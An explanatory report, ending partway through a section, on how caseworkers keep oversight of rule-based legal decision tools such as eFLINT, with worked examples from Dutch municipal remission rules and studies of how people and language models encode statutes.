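# Human oversight of rule-based decision support in public administration: legal-status warnings, justified overrides and violation flags

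## Casework, rules and the official who decides

Public authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether to grant an allowance, issue a permit or impose a fine. The caseworker is the official who handles a case and either decides it or prepares the decision for a colleague to sign. In rule-based decision support, people translate laws and policies into machine-readable rules, and software applies the rules to the facts of a case and shows the caseworker which steps they permit. Human oversight here means whatever lets the caseworker understand that output, disagree with it and act otherwise. Most of the tools described in research are prototypes, and the working program may lack features that appear in the design.

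Much of the material comes from the Netherlands, where one general statute covers administrative decisions and agencies began automating student grants in the 1960s. Procedures in other countries differ in detail.

### The course of a case

For the master's thesis *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT* (University of Amsterdam), Verheijen (2024) interviewed seven people at four organisations about how they handle cases. One organisation handled only requests for an allowance, where only the amount varied. Others had hundreds of processes, each with slightly different steps. All shared a short core process in which a request comes in, an official decides based on the available information, and the authority reports the decision to the client.

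Verheijen's prototype ran on the individual income allowance of the city of Utrecht, a municipal payment for residents on a low income. Under the Ministry of Justice's *General Administrative Law Act* (2009), the ministry's English text of the Dutch statute, applicants sign and date the request, describe the decision they want and supply the documents they can reasonably be expected to obtain. If too much is missing, the authority may decline to consider the application, but only after giving the applicant a chance to complete it.

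The authority must then gather the relevant facts itself, so a caseworker cannot simply rule on what the applicant sent. Verheijen's interviewees received information through online forms, e-mail, phone calls, paper and conversations, often in pieces. Several people may work on one file. Some organisations require two officials to approve a step, some split the steps between departments, and some have to ask an outside body such as the police. Before refusing an application because of information that contradicts the applicant's own, the caseworker must normally give the applicant a chance to respond. The authority may skip this step in many decisions about money, provided that an objection can still undo all the harm.

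The caseworker weighs the interests that the decision directly affects, and the harm to the applicant must not be out of proportion to the decision's purpose. The caseworker then grants the application, refuses it, or decides not to consider it. The decision has no legal effect until the authority gives notice of it, usually by sending it to the applicant. The notice must give the reasons, cite the legal provision behind them where possible, and explain how and by when the applicant can object.

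An applicant who objects to a decision asks the same authority to reconsider it. The authority then processes the case again and makes another decision. The applicant has six weeks to object and must normally do so before going to court, and the original decision may still take effect in the meantime, according to the law firm Law & More's *Objection procedure (bezwaar)*. Only decisions are open to objection, so a resident who thinks the municipality's general rules are wrong cannot object to the rules themselves, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Objecting to and appealing against a decision of a public authority*.

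In June 2026, the interior minister told parliament that the government would rework important parts of a bill strengthening the Act's safeguards and introduce it in stages, after agencies had reported on what they could carry out (Heerma, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*).

### Power, duty, discretion and policy rule

A power is the legal ability to change someone's legal position. Dutch municipalities, for example, can cancel a local tax bill for a household whose income and assets are low enough. The explanatory notes to Gemeente Zandvoort's *Verordening kwijtschelding gemeentelijke belastingen Zandvoort 2026* (2025), the tax remission ordinance of a small coastal town, explicitly describe this as a power, not an obligation. The town's collection officer exercises it. A resident who disagrees files an administrative appeal with a different authority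 instead of the ordinary objection. Zandvoort's council has excluded the tourist tax from remission, so the officer has no power to waive a tourist tax bill.

A duty is something that one party must do for another, often before a deadline. An authority that receives an application must decide within the period that the law sets or, where the law sets none, within a reasonable period. The reasonable period ends after eight weeks unless the authority has told the applicant to expect a later date. In the 2009 text, an authority that stays silent for two weeks after a written notice of default owes the applicant €20 a day, rising in steps to €40, for at most 42 days and a maximum of €1,260. Applicants have duties too, chiefly to supply information, and Verheijen's interviewees said that a decision on an incomplete file usually goes against the applicant. Duties differ from powers in a way that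 matters for a compliance tool, because an official can breach a duty by doing nothing but exceeds a power only by acting.

Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to weigh the circumstances. In the Netherlands in the 1980s, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could lawfully write a ticket or give only a stern warning, depending on the impression the driver made. Software that checks for legality can mark both options as allowed, but it cannot help the officer choose between them.

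A policy rule is a rule an authority sets for how it will weigh interests, establish facts or interpret vague terms when it uses a power. Suppose a municipality may give parking permits to people who "regularly" care for a relative, and it adopts a policy rule that "regularly" means twice a week. Residents can rely on that rule. IPLO, a Dutch government information service, notes that people can argue on appeal that a decision conflicts with the authority's own policy rule. But a policy rule is less binding than a statute, because special circumstances can oblige the authority to depart from it, for example when a daughter comes only once a week but stays for two days. Once encoded, a statutory condition and a policy rule may look alike on the screen, so a caseworker who sees "not allowed" needs to know which of them produced it.

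### A tool that advises, a system that decides, a model that learns

Software can play different roles in this process. In Verheijen's design, a rule-based tool advises the caseworker. The caseworker answers questions about the applicant, and a rule model in eFLINT, a programming language for legal norms, computes the legal status of each possible next step as allowed, not allowed or indefinite. The caseworker can overrule the outcome.

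Some rule-based systems apply the same sort of rules without a caseworker. Dutch speeding fines work this way. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, a central collection agency's computers turn the violation into a fixed fine, and the letter goes out.

A model that learns from data does not need anyone to write rules for the case. Developers train it on past records to make predictions. The police in Durham, England, introduced one in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and often followed the model, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

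An advising tool gives a caseworker something definite to disagree with. In principle, the caseworker can trace a "not allowed" to a written rule and from there to an article of law, and can dispute either link, because the rule may misstate the article or the article may allow discretion that this applicant needs. A risk score gives the caseworker nothing comparable to dispute. A system that decides alone does contain written rules, but no official can question them until the citizen complains. It therefore makes most sense to ask how an official stays in control when the tool only advises, though an advisory role does not guarantee that control. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a support tool as if it decided alone wherever staff rely heavily on its suggestions, and the law has a separate test for when a decision counts as automated.

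### From the counter to the software designer

The line between advising and deciding has moved gradually before. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced the shift through Dutch student grants and traffic fines. It started from the "street-level bureaucrat", political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has substantial discretion over what those citizens receive.

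Student grants once depended almost wholly on individual officials. They knew many of the students, estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Each time the agency automated a step, it had to standardise the earlier ones, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. By the late 1990s applicants were entering most of the data themselves.

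Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last a system-level bureaucracy. Over these stages, discretion passed to the designers, legal staff and IT specialists who chose the definitions and settled what vague terms would mean. Their choices could be legally wrong. An administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance software. Such an error affects more people than one official's mistake because the software applies it to everyone the rule covers.

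Officials at the old counter could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody with a car could pay for their own education. Automation ended such decisions, and Bovens and Zouridis cite work by Groothuis and Svensson from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. The same research raises a concern about advisory tools, because most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suspected that the screen-level arrangement, with an official in front of a partly automated process, might be constitutionally the worst of their three forms.

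Bovens and Zouridis's argument is a fair challenge to keeping a caseworker in charge, but they confined it to organisations like the two Dutch agencies they drew on, which process huge numbers of similar cases. They also noted that laws in if/then form are easy to turn into algorithms, while laws that only list the interests to weigh are not. Another drawback they described is the rigidity of full automation. Under the old traffic system, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing, but nobody could do so under the automated one. Their proposals included hardship clauses that let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm does not cover.

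The caseworker's control matters for the same reason. Objections come only after the decision, and only from people who know something is wrong and have the energy to pursue it. In an advisory arrangement, the caseworker can compare the encoded rule with the person's actual situation before the decision affects them. If the caseworker only presses a button, nobody makes that comparison, even though the file still names an official.

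### What human oversight is, and when it can act

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The definition covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that use AI.

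Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs a technical means to override the system, access to the information needed to judge its output, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that suit the role. Software can supply the first two, but whether a caseworker dares to use them depends mostly on the employer.

Oversight can happen at three moments in a single step of a case, such as granting the Utrecht allowance. Before the action, the caseworker sees the step's computed legal status, with a warning if the step is not allowed. At the action, the caseworker either follows the tool or overrides it and records written reasons, called a motivation. After the action, a violation flag in the file marks any breach under the rule model so that a colleague or supervisor can review it.

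In Verheijen's interface design, officials could still carry out a step that was not allowed, but they would see a warning and have to give a reason, and a red sign would mark the step afterwards. Another developer built the prototype under time pressure. It showed statuses and the red sign, but it gave no warning, did not require a reason and did not explain why a step was not allowed. Six people tried the prototype, and their sessions provide evidence about the usability of the screens but hardly any about warnings or justified overrides.

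The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. On that view, the status, the warning and the override matter most. The flag can sometimes prevent harm too. Under the Dutch Act, a decision has no effect before notice, so a reviewer who sees the flag before the letter is sent can stop it. After that, the authority has to amend or withdraw a decision the applicant may already be relying on.

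## How a tool works out whether an action is allowed

A label such as "not allowed" is the result of a process that starts with a legal text. The main example here is eFLINT, the language behind Verheijen's prototype. Van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *eFLINT* and distinguished three kinds of work. Interpretation turns legal texts into a general understanding of the norms. Qualification gives legal meaning to the events of one case. Assessment compares the case with the norms.

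A computer can do the assessment, because the outcome follows mechanically once people have written down an interpretation and the facts. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) point out in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* that interpretation and qualification take legal judgment, and that people sometimes dispute them in court.

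### Interpreting the legal text

eFLINT stands for "executable FLINT". FLINT is a language for recording an interpretation of a legal text, and Calculemus is the step-by-step method that goes with it. *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT*, which evaluates both against guidelines for modelling norms, describes their aim as producing interpretations that machines can run and people without special training can understand.

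An analyst searches the sentences of a law for actions, actors, duties and facts, and copies the relevant words into forms called frames. The frame for an act has slots for who performs it, who undergoes it, what must be true beforehand, and what the act creates and ends. In an example about church marriages, the act is assisting at a marriage, the actor is a priest or a higher church official, and the recipients are the spouses. The act ends a "marriage attempt" and creates a "valid marriage".

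A set of frames represents one interpretation of the law. *Deontic Paradoxes in Library Lending Regulations* (2022) describes FLINT as a way to capture specific interpretations so that people can discuss and compare them. FLINT does not determine which interpretation is right, so every later label depends on the one someone chose when writing the frames.

Software can translate the marriage frame directly into eFLINT code that runs, but the code treats "valid marriage" as a single yes-or-no fact, so it can represent only one valid marriage at a time. That is enough for analysing one historical case, but not for a registry. A developer has to repair the code by either assuming a single couple or attaching the spouses to the fact, and the legal text doesn't indicate which to choose.

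ICTU, a Dutch government IT organisation, tried out an editor with its own domain experts. In this editor, language-processing software drafts the frames, a legal expert corrects them, and a software expert refines the generated code. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller found that the split between FLINT and eFLINT made it hard for the legal and software experts to work together. *Building a framework for norms and rules* sets out the method in five steps: set the task, collect the sources, interpret them, make the interpretations executable, and carry out the task. Van Doesburg writes there that he and his colleagues have not yet found a general model for the fourth step. *Norms and rules* (2026), a PhD thesis on FLINT, tests the method on two case studies in immigration law and reports that an open-source tool for large-scale use is still under development.

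### Qualifying the facts of the case

The standard example of qualification is a raised arm, which counts as asking to speak in a classroom and as a bid at an auction. Casework raises many less obvious questions, such as whether a monthly gift from a parent counts as income, or whether a student who sleeps at a friend's flat four nights a week counts as a resident.

One participant who tried Verheijen's prototype ran into this. The test instructions described a person who lived in Utrecht, and the form asked whether the person was registered with the municipality. The participant reasoned that living somewhere does not prove registration and chose "unknown", a cautious answer that was legally sound. The prototype then allowed no action, and the participant had to change the answer to continue the test.

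A typed-in fact therefore often contains a legal conclusion that the software cannot check. Some systems are deliberately designed around this. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert system for the EU's data protection law that encodes only the general rules, for example that a legal obligation can be a ground for processing personal data. Privacy experts supply the conclusions that depend on the case, such as which ground applies and whether the people concerned know the purpose. The system records these conclusions and is meant to cancel them periodically so that someone has to reassess them. The same arrangement would suit a benefits office, since the person handling the file decides what vague terms mean.

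### Facts, acts and duties

Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen (2025), in *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool*, extended Verheijen's prototype and ran it on Amsterdam's rules for remission of municipal taxes. They compared the tool with the wishes caseworkers had expressed in interviews, but left new user tests for later. The sketch below adapts the central part of their model, with simpler names and an added line that shows when the act is available.

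```
Open Var income Identified by Int
Var income-limit Identified by Int
+income-limit(1574).

Act grant-remission
  Actor caseworker
  Recipient applicant
  Holds when application(applicant)
  Conditioned by income <= income-limit
  Creates remission-granted(applicant)

Physical send-approval-letter
  Syncs with grant-remission(caseworker, applicant)
```

An eFLINT program keeps a list of currently true facts, such as "the income limit is 1574". The list changes when somebody enters a fact or performs an act. A derivation rule adds facts that follow from others. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person is a child's legal parent if they are the natural or adoptive parent. When a user enters that Alice is Bob's natural parent, the program adds the fact that she is his legal parent.

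In eFLINT, an act is a special kind of fact, so `grant-remission` for a particular caseworker and applicant can be true or false. The act *holds* if someone has entered or created it as true, or if a derivation rule makes it true. It is *enabled* if it holds and all its preconditions, the `Conditioned by` lines, are also true. Before a resident applies, `grant-remission` does not hold for them, whatever they earn. After they apply, it holds, but it is enabled only if their income is within the limit. The caseworker sees any act that is not enabled as "not allowed", so a missing application and an excessive income get the same label, though a caseworker would deal with them very differently.

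When an act has several derivation rules, any one of them is enough, but all of its preconditions must be true. A developer can therefore add a new ground for remission as another derivation rule, or a new restriction as another precondition, in a separate file without changing the original code. A municipality could keep the statute in one file and its own policy rules in another. Researchers have done something similar, adding the rules of a medical consortium's data agreement on top of EU data protection law.

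When somebody performs an act that is not enabled, the program registers a violation but the act still takes effect, so `remission-granted` becomes true. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller chose this to keep permission separate from power, because someone can change another person's legal position while breaking a rule. This makes sense for remission, since the resident will rely on an approval letter even if it was sent in error. It fits less well where the sender had no authority at all, such as a temp who signs in the collection officer's place. A developer who wants such an act to do nothing has to write an extra condition on its effects.

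Duties have a holder, a claimant and, usually, one or more violation conditions. In the 2020 paper's example, Bob asks Alice for help with his homework, which creates a duty for her to help. She violates the duty if the homework falls due before she has helped, even though every action in the example is permitted. In the Amsterdam model, an application creates a duty to process it, but the published version attaches no violation condition, so a caseworker could leave an application unprocessed for a year without a violation.

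Adding the deadline takes more than one line of code because eFLINT has no clock. Something outside the model, such as a timer in the case system, must signal that the period has run out before the violation condition can become true.

### What someone does and what it counts as

Caseworkers grant remission by sending a letter. eFLINT calls sending the letter a physical action and granting remission an institutional action, meaning one that exists only because legal rules give it meaning. The `Syncs with` line connects the two, so that sending the approval letter also performs the grant. It fixes in advance how the letter qualifies legally, just as auction rules make a raised hand count as a bid.

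A physical action can trigger an institutional action, but not the reverse. Sending the letter grants the remission, but if the model recorded a grant by some other route, no letter would go out. A physical action is permitted unless it is linked to a prohibited institutional action. Conditions on a physical action determine only whether a person is able to do it. If the model required an address on file before anyone could send a letter, a missing address would make sending impossible without affecting whether it was lawful.

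In the Amsterdam tool, each button stands for a physical action, such as sending a letter, and its colour shows the status of the linked legal act. When a developer adds a letter to the model, a button for it appears without any edits to the screen itself. If someone has linked a letter to the wrong legal act, the button will show the status of the wrong act.

### When a fact is missing

By default, eFLINT treats a fact as false unless it has been entered or derived. This is sensible for facts that the model controls. If no step in the case has granted remission, for example, the applicant does not have it.

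The default is risky for facts about the applicant. The Amsterdam model has a yes-or-no fact for whether the applicant has reached pension age. Under the default, an applicant whose age nobody had checked would count as younger than that, and the program could then apply the limit for younger people without showing that the age was missing. The direction of the error depends on how the rule is worded. A blank answer blocks the application if a condition requires residence in the city, but lets it through if the condition is that the applicant does *not* own a second home.

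Developers can avoid this by declaring a type of fact `Open`, as Steketee and colleagues did for age and pension age. An open fact can be true, false or unknown. When the program needs an unknown fact to work out a condition, it stops and reports which one is missing. It can resume once someone supplies that fact. The 2026 paper's rule of thumb is to open facts that the model's own actions never change, which covers most of what an applicant puts on a form. In the Amsterdam tool, a yes-or-no question has three buttons, for true, false and unknown.

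"Unknown" is a status for facts, while "indefinite" is one for actions. Verheijen planned the indefinite status for cases where there is too little information or where a law conflicts with an organisation's own policy. Open types provide for missing information, but eFLINT has no such mechanism for conflict, because it treats a prohibition simply as the absence of permission and cannot rank norms from different sources. If the statute permits a payment but a policy rule, encoded as a further precondition, forbids it, the program computes "not allowed" and shows no conflict.

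The Amsterdam tool does not go as far as Verheijen's design either. Steketee and colleagues describe only two button colours, dark blue for an enabled action and red for a disabled one.

### An applicant with an income of 1,600

The Amsterdam model stores the figure 1574 under a name that translates roughly as the limit for people below pension age with a partner. The code gives no unit, but euros a month is a natural guess. Suppose this limit applies to an applicant who has filed an application and has an income of 1,600. The caseworker wants to know whether they may send the approval letter.

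1. The application is on file, so `grant-remission` holds.
2. The program checks the precondition. Is 1,600 less than or equal to 1,574? It is not, by 26.
3. The act therefore holds but is not enabled.
4. The approval letter is linked to the act, so sending it would be a violation. The status is "not allowed".

Suppose the applicant has left the income box empty and income is an open type, as in the sketch. The first step goes as before. At the second, the program has no number to compare with 1,574, so it stops and reports that it needs the income. In Verheijen's terms the status is "indefinite", and the caseworker next asks the applicant for a payslip. Entering zero instead would be a mistake, because the program would compare 0 with 1,574 and compute "allowed".

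Finally, suppose the applicant's income is 1,600 again and the city raises the limit to 1,650. A developer changes one number in the model. The comparison now succeeds, so the act is enabled and its status is "allowed".

| Income | Limit | Is income within the limit? | Status of the approval letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,574 | No, 26 over | Not allowed |
| Unknown | 1,574 | Cannot be computed | Indefinite |
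| 1,600 | 1,650 | Yes, 50 under | Allowed |

The applicant's circumstances are the same in the first and third rows, so the limit the program uses matters a great deal. Steketee and colleagues keep each version of the model in its own file and record which version a case uses, because changing the rules under a running case can cause unwanted behaviour. New cases get the current version. Two applicants with the same income could therefore see different statuses if one filed the day before the change and the other the day after. That is correct only if the new limit legally applies to new applications alone, which a lawyer has to determine before anyone decides which file to edit.

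The comparison sign also matters. An applicant on exactly 1,574 qualifies under "less than or equal to" but would not if the city's rules said "less than", a difference of one character in the code.

"Allowed" and "not allowed" both have narrow meanings here. The model encodes the grant as a power, like the one in the Zandvoort ordinance. "Not allowed" concerns only the grant and does not create a duty to refuse. The comparison does not settle the legal question of whether the caseworker may still help someone who is 26 over the limit.

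### The program that does the computing

Even when the rules and facts are fixed, the answer depends on the interpreter, the program that runs the rules. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, found that eFLINT's original interpreter sometimes gave wrong answers on rules containing the word "not". In their example, an administrator controls a dataset only if no other user does, and Amy then takes control of the X-ray data. The original interpreter still reported the administrator as a controller, and renaming the type `user` to `agent` reversed its answer. Legal rules with exceptions often have this form, such as "the limit applies unless another provision does".

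They fixed this by translating eFLINT into Clingo, an established logic-programming system with precisely defined behaviour. When rules contradict each other, the new interpreter returns no answer or several, so the developer can see that the rules are at fault. On a 1,543-line set of data-sharing rules, the most complex test took the original interpreter 19.5 seconds, longer than most caseworkers would wait for a button to change colour, and the new one about 3.7 seconds.

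The new interpreter, however, does not yet handle open types or distinguish physical from institutional actions. A case tool that needs the indefinite status must keep using the slower program or work around the gap. The developers are working on adding the missing features.

Both programs are also limited in what they can explain. Steketee and colleagues present step-by-step explanation as a strength of eFLINT, but admit that the output is not always comprehensible. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller write of their own software that neither interpreter can show how a particular fact came to be true or false. The Amsterdam tool also doesn't link actions to articles of law, although most of the interviewed users had wanted this. For now, a caseworker who sees "not allowed" may have to find the reason without much help from the tool.

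The 2026 paper lists eleven software systems that use eFLINT. Only one of them, a Dutch platform for exchanging mobility and city data, is in operational use. The case management tool is a proof of concept.

### Languages for sums and languages for norms

Most rule languages that governments use for taxes and benefits work differently from eFLINT. The Dutch Tax Administration developed RegelSpraak, a controlled natural language. Its rules look like ordinary Dutch but follow strict patterns, so lawyers and programmers can read the same text. Catala is a programming language for laws that contain calculations, and lawyers and programmers write its rules together. It is well suited to statutes that state a general rule and then add exceptions.

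RegelSpraak and Catala describe calculations. Given an income and a household, a program in either language could work out the right limit and the amount of remission, probably more readably than one in eFLINT. But neither language has built-in notions of permission, duty or power. A program in either can compute that 1,600 is more than 1,574, but it has no ready-made way to express that an application gives the authority a duty to decide, or that one person's letter changes another's position. eFLINT can label actions because it can follow a case from one step to the next.

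eFLINT is harder to read as a result. Its designers say it is not user-friendly enough for legal experts without software skills, and they see a RegelSpraak-like language as one possible front end for a future version. An office that only needs to calculate amounts correctly has little reason to choose eFLINT.

Such languages are hard to compare because researchers have used different criteria. *A Systematic Approach to Assess Languages Proposed for Rules as Code* (Ali, Sileno and Van Engers, 2025) merges three earlier sets of criteria and adds others from research on why organisations adopt technology. Its fifteen categories cover the language itself (such as its formal meaning and its handling of time), the organisation (such as usability and maintenance) and the outside world (such as international cooperation).

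The framework has been applied only to RegelSpraak, which did well on institutional support, long use in practice and ease of reading. RegelSpraak's formal foundations are only partial, and it depends on a separate system, ALEF, to run its rules. It also has no mechanism for linking a rule to its legal source, so the tax administration uses another method and tool for that. Because only one language has been scored, an agency cannot yet use the framework to choose between languages. The framework may also favour a language with a large organisation behind it. Van Engers, one of the framework's authors, also helped to design eFLINT, which has not yet been assessed with it.

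In another comparison from 2025, *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino tested how well AI language models can write the rules. Four models translated 48 simple scenarios into a formal notation and back into English, and Sileno and Marino measured how much of the meaning survived. The notations were ODRL, a web standard for conditions on the use of digital content, and DCPL, which Sileno helped to design. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, DCPL scored between 0.78 and 0.83 and ODRL between 0.58 and 0.75. Giving a model a notation's formal grammar made its formal output more consistent, but the English that came back was further from the original. The scenarios were short, and neither notation can compute a status by itself. Sileno and Marino list eFLINT, Catala and nine other languages as current options but have not yet tested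 them.

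## When the computed status is wrong

An interpreter can run its rules correctly and still show the wrong status. A rule may misstate the law or be out of date, the file may contain a false fact, or the rules may not cover the applicant's situation. The caseworker sees the same "not allowed" in each case. They can correct a false fact in the file themselves, but a developer has to fix a wrong rule.

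### Errors in the rule

One wrong word can make an encoding misstate the law. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate, and a business that says it negotiated a standard term has to prove it. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had AI language models encode this provision. One model joined two conditions with "and" instead of "or", so a term counted as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance *and* could not prove negotiation. In an invented test case, a gym manager improvises a clause during the sign-up meeting, capping the gym's liability for injuries at €500, and the new member has no say in it. Nobody drafted the clause in advance, so the faulty encoding concluded that it was not unfair. Two other models' encodings correctly found it unfair.

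A rule can also be correct when someone writes it and wrong a year later. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers were late in adding cost-of-living adjustments to Colorado's benefits system. Until they did, the system kept using the old figures.

A system that loads the newest text of a law can still compute the wrong status if it omits a transitional provision. Small and medium-sized companies in Korea get tax, finance and procurement benefits. In 2015 the government replaced a size test based on staff and capital with one based on revenue, but companies that had qualified under the old test kept their status until 31 March 2018. This exception is in the closing provisions of the amending decree, so an encoding of only the main text would have marked any of those companies over the revenue limit as too large from 2015. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal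 Rules Against Independent Records*, compared an encoding of the Korean rules with the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports, using 10,901 yearly records. Adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

The interpretation of the same provision is also contested. Lawyers can read it as giving companies above the ceilings a further three-year grace period after March 2018, or as ending their status on that date. Bae encoded the stricter reading. The two readings gave different answers for 189 yearly records, and the companies' disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. That is evidence of how companies understood the rule, but it does not settle what the rule means.

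A tool that contains only one reading of a rule will show a definite status, with no sign that another reading exists. Hulstijn (2024), in *Evidence-based Compliance Engineering*, recommends keeping a separate formal version of each interpretation, strict or lenient, so that an organisation can compare their consequences before choosing one. A caseworker would benefit from knowing which interpretation the organisation chose.

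### Errors in the facts, and cases the rules miss

Even a correct rule gives a wrong answer if the facts are wrong. A US federal service that matches names across databases to find parents who owe child support once identified the wrong man as owing $206,000. According to Citron, the man and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

Copying data between systems causes subtler errors. Kaptijn and Klaver (2024), in *Assessment of Rules as Code methods*, point out that Dutch law contains numerous slightly different definitions of having a "partner". A "yes" that is true for one benefit may therefore be false for another, even though nobody made a typing error. Missing data is another risk. Hulstijn notes that many compliance tools treat it as proof that something is false, and eFLINT does the same by default.

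Some legal terms are too vague for a computer to apply. In Germany, hospitals need a minimum volume of certain treatments, but health insurers also have to judge whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a particular hospital. Bae found that, over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were nevertheless entitled to provide the treatment rose from 34% to 64%. A rule that only compared the volume with the threshold would have been wrong about all of these entitled sites. The encoder should mark such terms for a person to decide.

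Rules also fail in situations their author did not think of. In 2005, people in Florida could apply for public assistance only through an online form, and its menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Eligibility workers could not overrule the form, because the relative could not submit an application. Warnings and overrides on a caseworker's screen cannot help in such cases. The state later settled a legal challenge and agreed to add the option.

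### Three people encode the same statute

Contested interpretations would matter less if careful people usually encoded a law the same way. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested this with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on a larger encoding project. The assistants encoded the law in a language with built-in symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

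In the first week, each coder separately encoded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act that allow fair use of a work for research or study, criticism, parody and news reporting. They had up to 7.5 hours and could not talk to each other. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms, then separately encoded three other sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it.

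A program compared the coders in pairs. It divided the number of terms or rules that two coders shared by the average number they had written. The researchers then tidied the files, for example by removing filler words and putting verbs in the same tense, and ran the comparison again.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
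| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Even with agreed terms and tidied files, fewer than four in ten rules matched. These figures overstate the legal disagreement, because two coders can express the same logic differently, for example by writing "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. With only three coders, and different sections in each week, the experiment also cannot show exactly how much the meeting helped.

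Some of the differences, however, were legal. The Act lists five matters that someone "shall" consider when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders encoded these as obligations, and the third encoded them as plain facts. In the article's printed rules, only one of the three coders included how much of the work had been copied. Another coder merged "research or study" into one term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

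Agreeing on terms made the coders more consistent, but they could all have agreed on a wrong term. Witt and colleagues therefore add a separate check of the encoding against the statute's wording, context and purpose, and against case law. Even this check cannot guarantee a correct encoding, because Australian courts rule only on actual disputes and cannot tell an agency in advance whether its reading is right.

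### Language models as encoders

Understaffed agencies may be tempted to have AI write the rules. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) mentions a US state agency that claimed its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. How much to trust such a claim depends on what the tests measure.

The high scores for translating law into code mostly reflect whether the code is well formed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. 88.8% of the resulting code was syntactically valid, meaning it followed the grammar of the programming language. A program with the wrong income limit would pass that test. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned 13 US state laws on reporting data breaches into code. Nearly all of the code compiled,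 and the model identified most types of legal detail accurately.

Scores are lower when researchers test the decisions that the code produces. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) used 95 rule models from the Dutch government portal where people check, for example, whether they must notify the authorities before putting up a wind turbine. GPT-5.1 wrote its own versions from the legal text, and Graus ran both sets on the same scenarios. On average, the two versions gave the same outcome in 51–53% of scenarios. Giving GPT-5.1 a list of the questions and possible answers made the structure of its versions much more like the official ones, but a similar structure did not guarantee the same outcome. Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, so the result does not show the best that language models can do. The test also treats the official models as correct,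 although they may contain errors.

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models each encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for combinations of facts on which two encodings gave different answers. This method needs no answer key. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Eight models' encodings split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans a system, marketed to police, that infers people's race from their faces. The European Commission and civil-society groups read the relevant exception differently, so in this case the software had found a real legal dispute.

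The method cannot detect mistakes that the models share. One of the two models that got the gym contract right had, elsewhere in its encoding, the same flaw as the model that got it wrong. Each model was also given only the text of a single article, without the guidance or case law a lawyer would consult.

Bae had four models write the Korean rules and graded their rules against both his own encoding and the company records. His method of selecting the relevant provisions for the models looked better than the alternatives when graded against his encoding. For three of the four models, its lead was smaller when graded against the records, though partly because of how he had set up the comparison. An agency that checks a model's rules only against its own lawyers' reading may likewise overrate the rules, because the model can score well by making the same mistakes as the lawyers.

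### Colorado's benefits system

The Colorado Benefits Management System works out who qualifies for benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state introduced it in 2004 after piloting it for twenty days in a few counties. According to Citron, the contractor's programmers had not tested whether the encoded rules matched the law.

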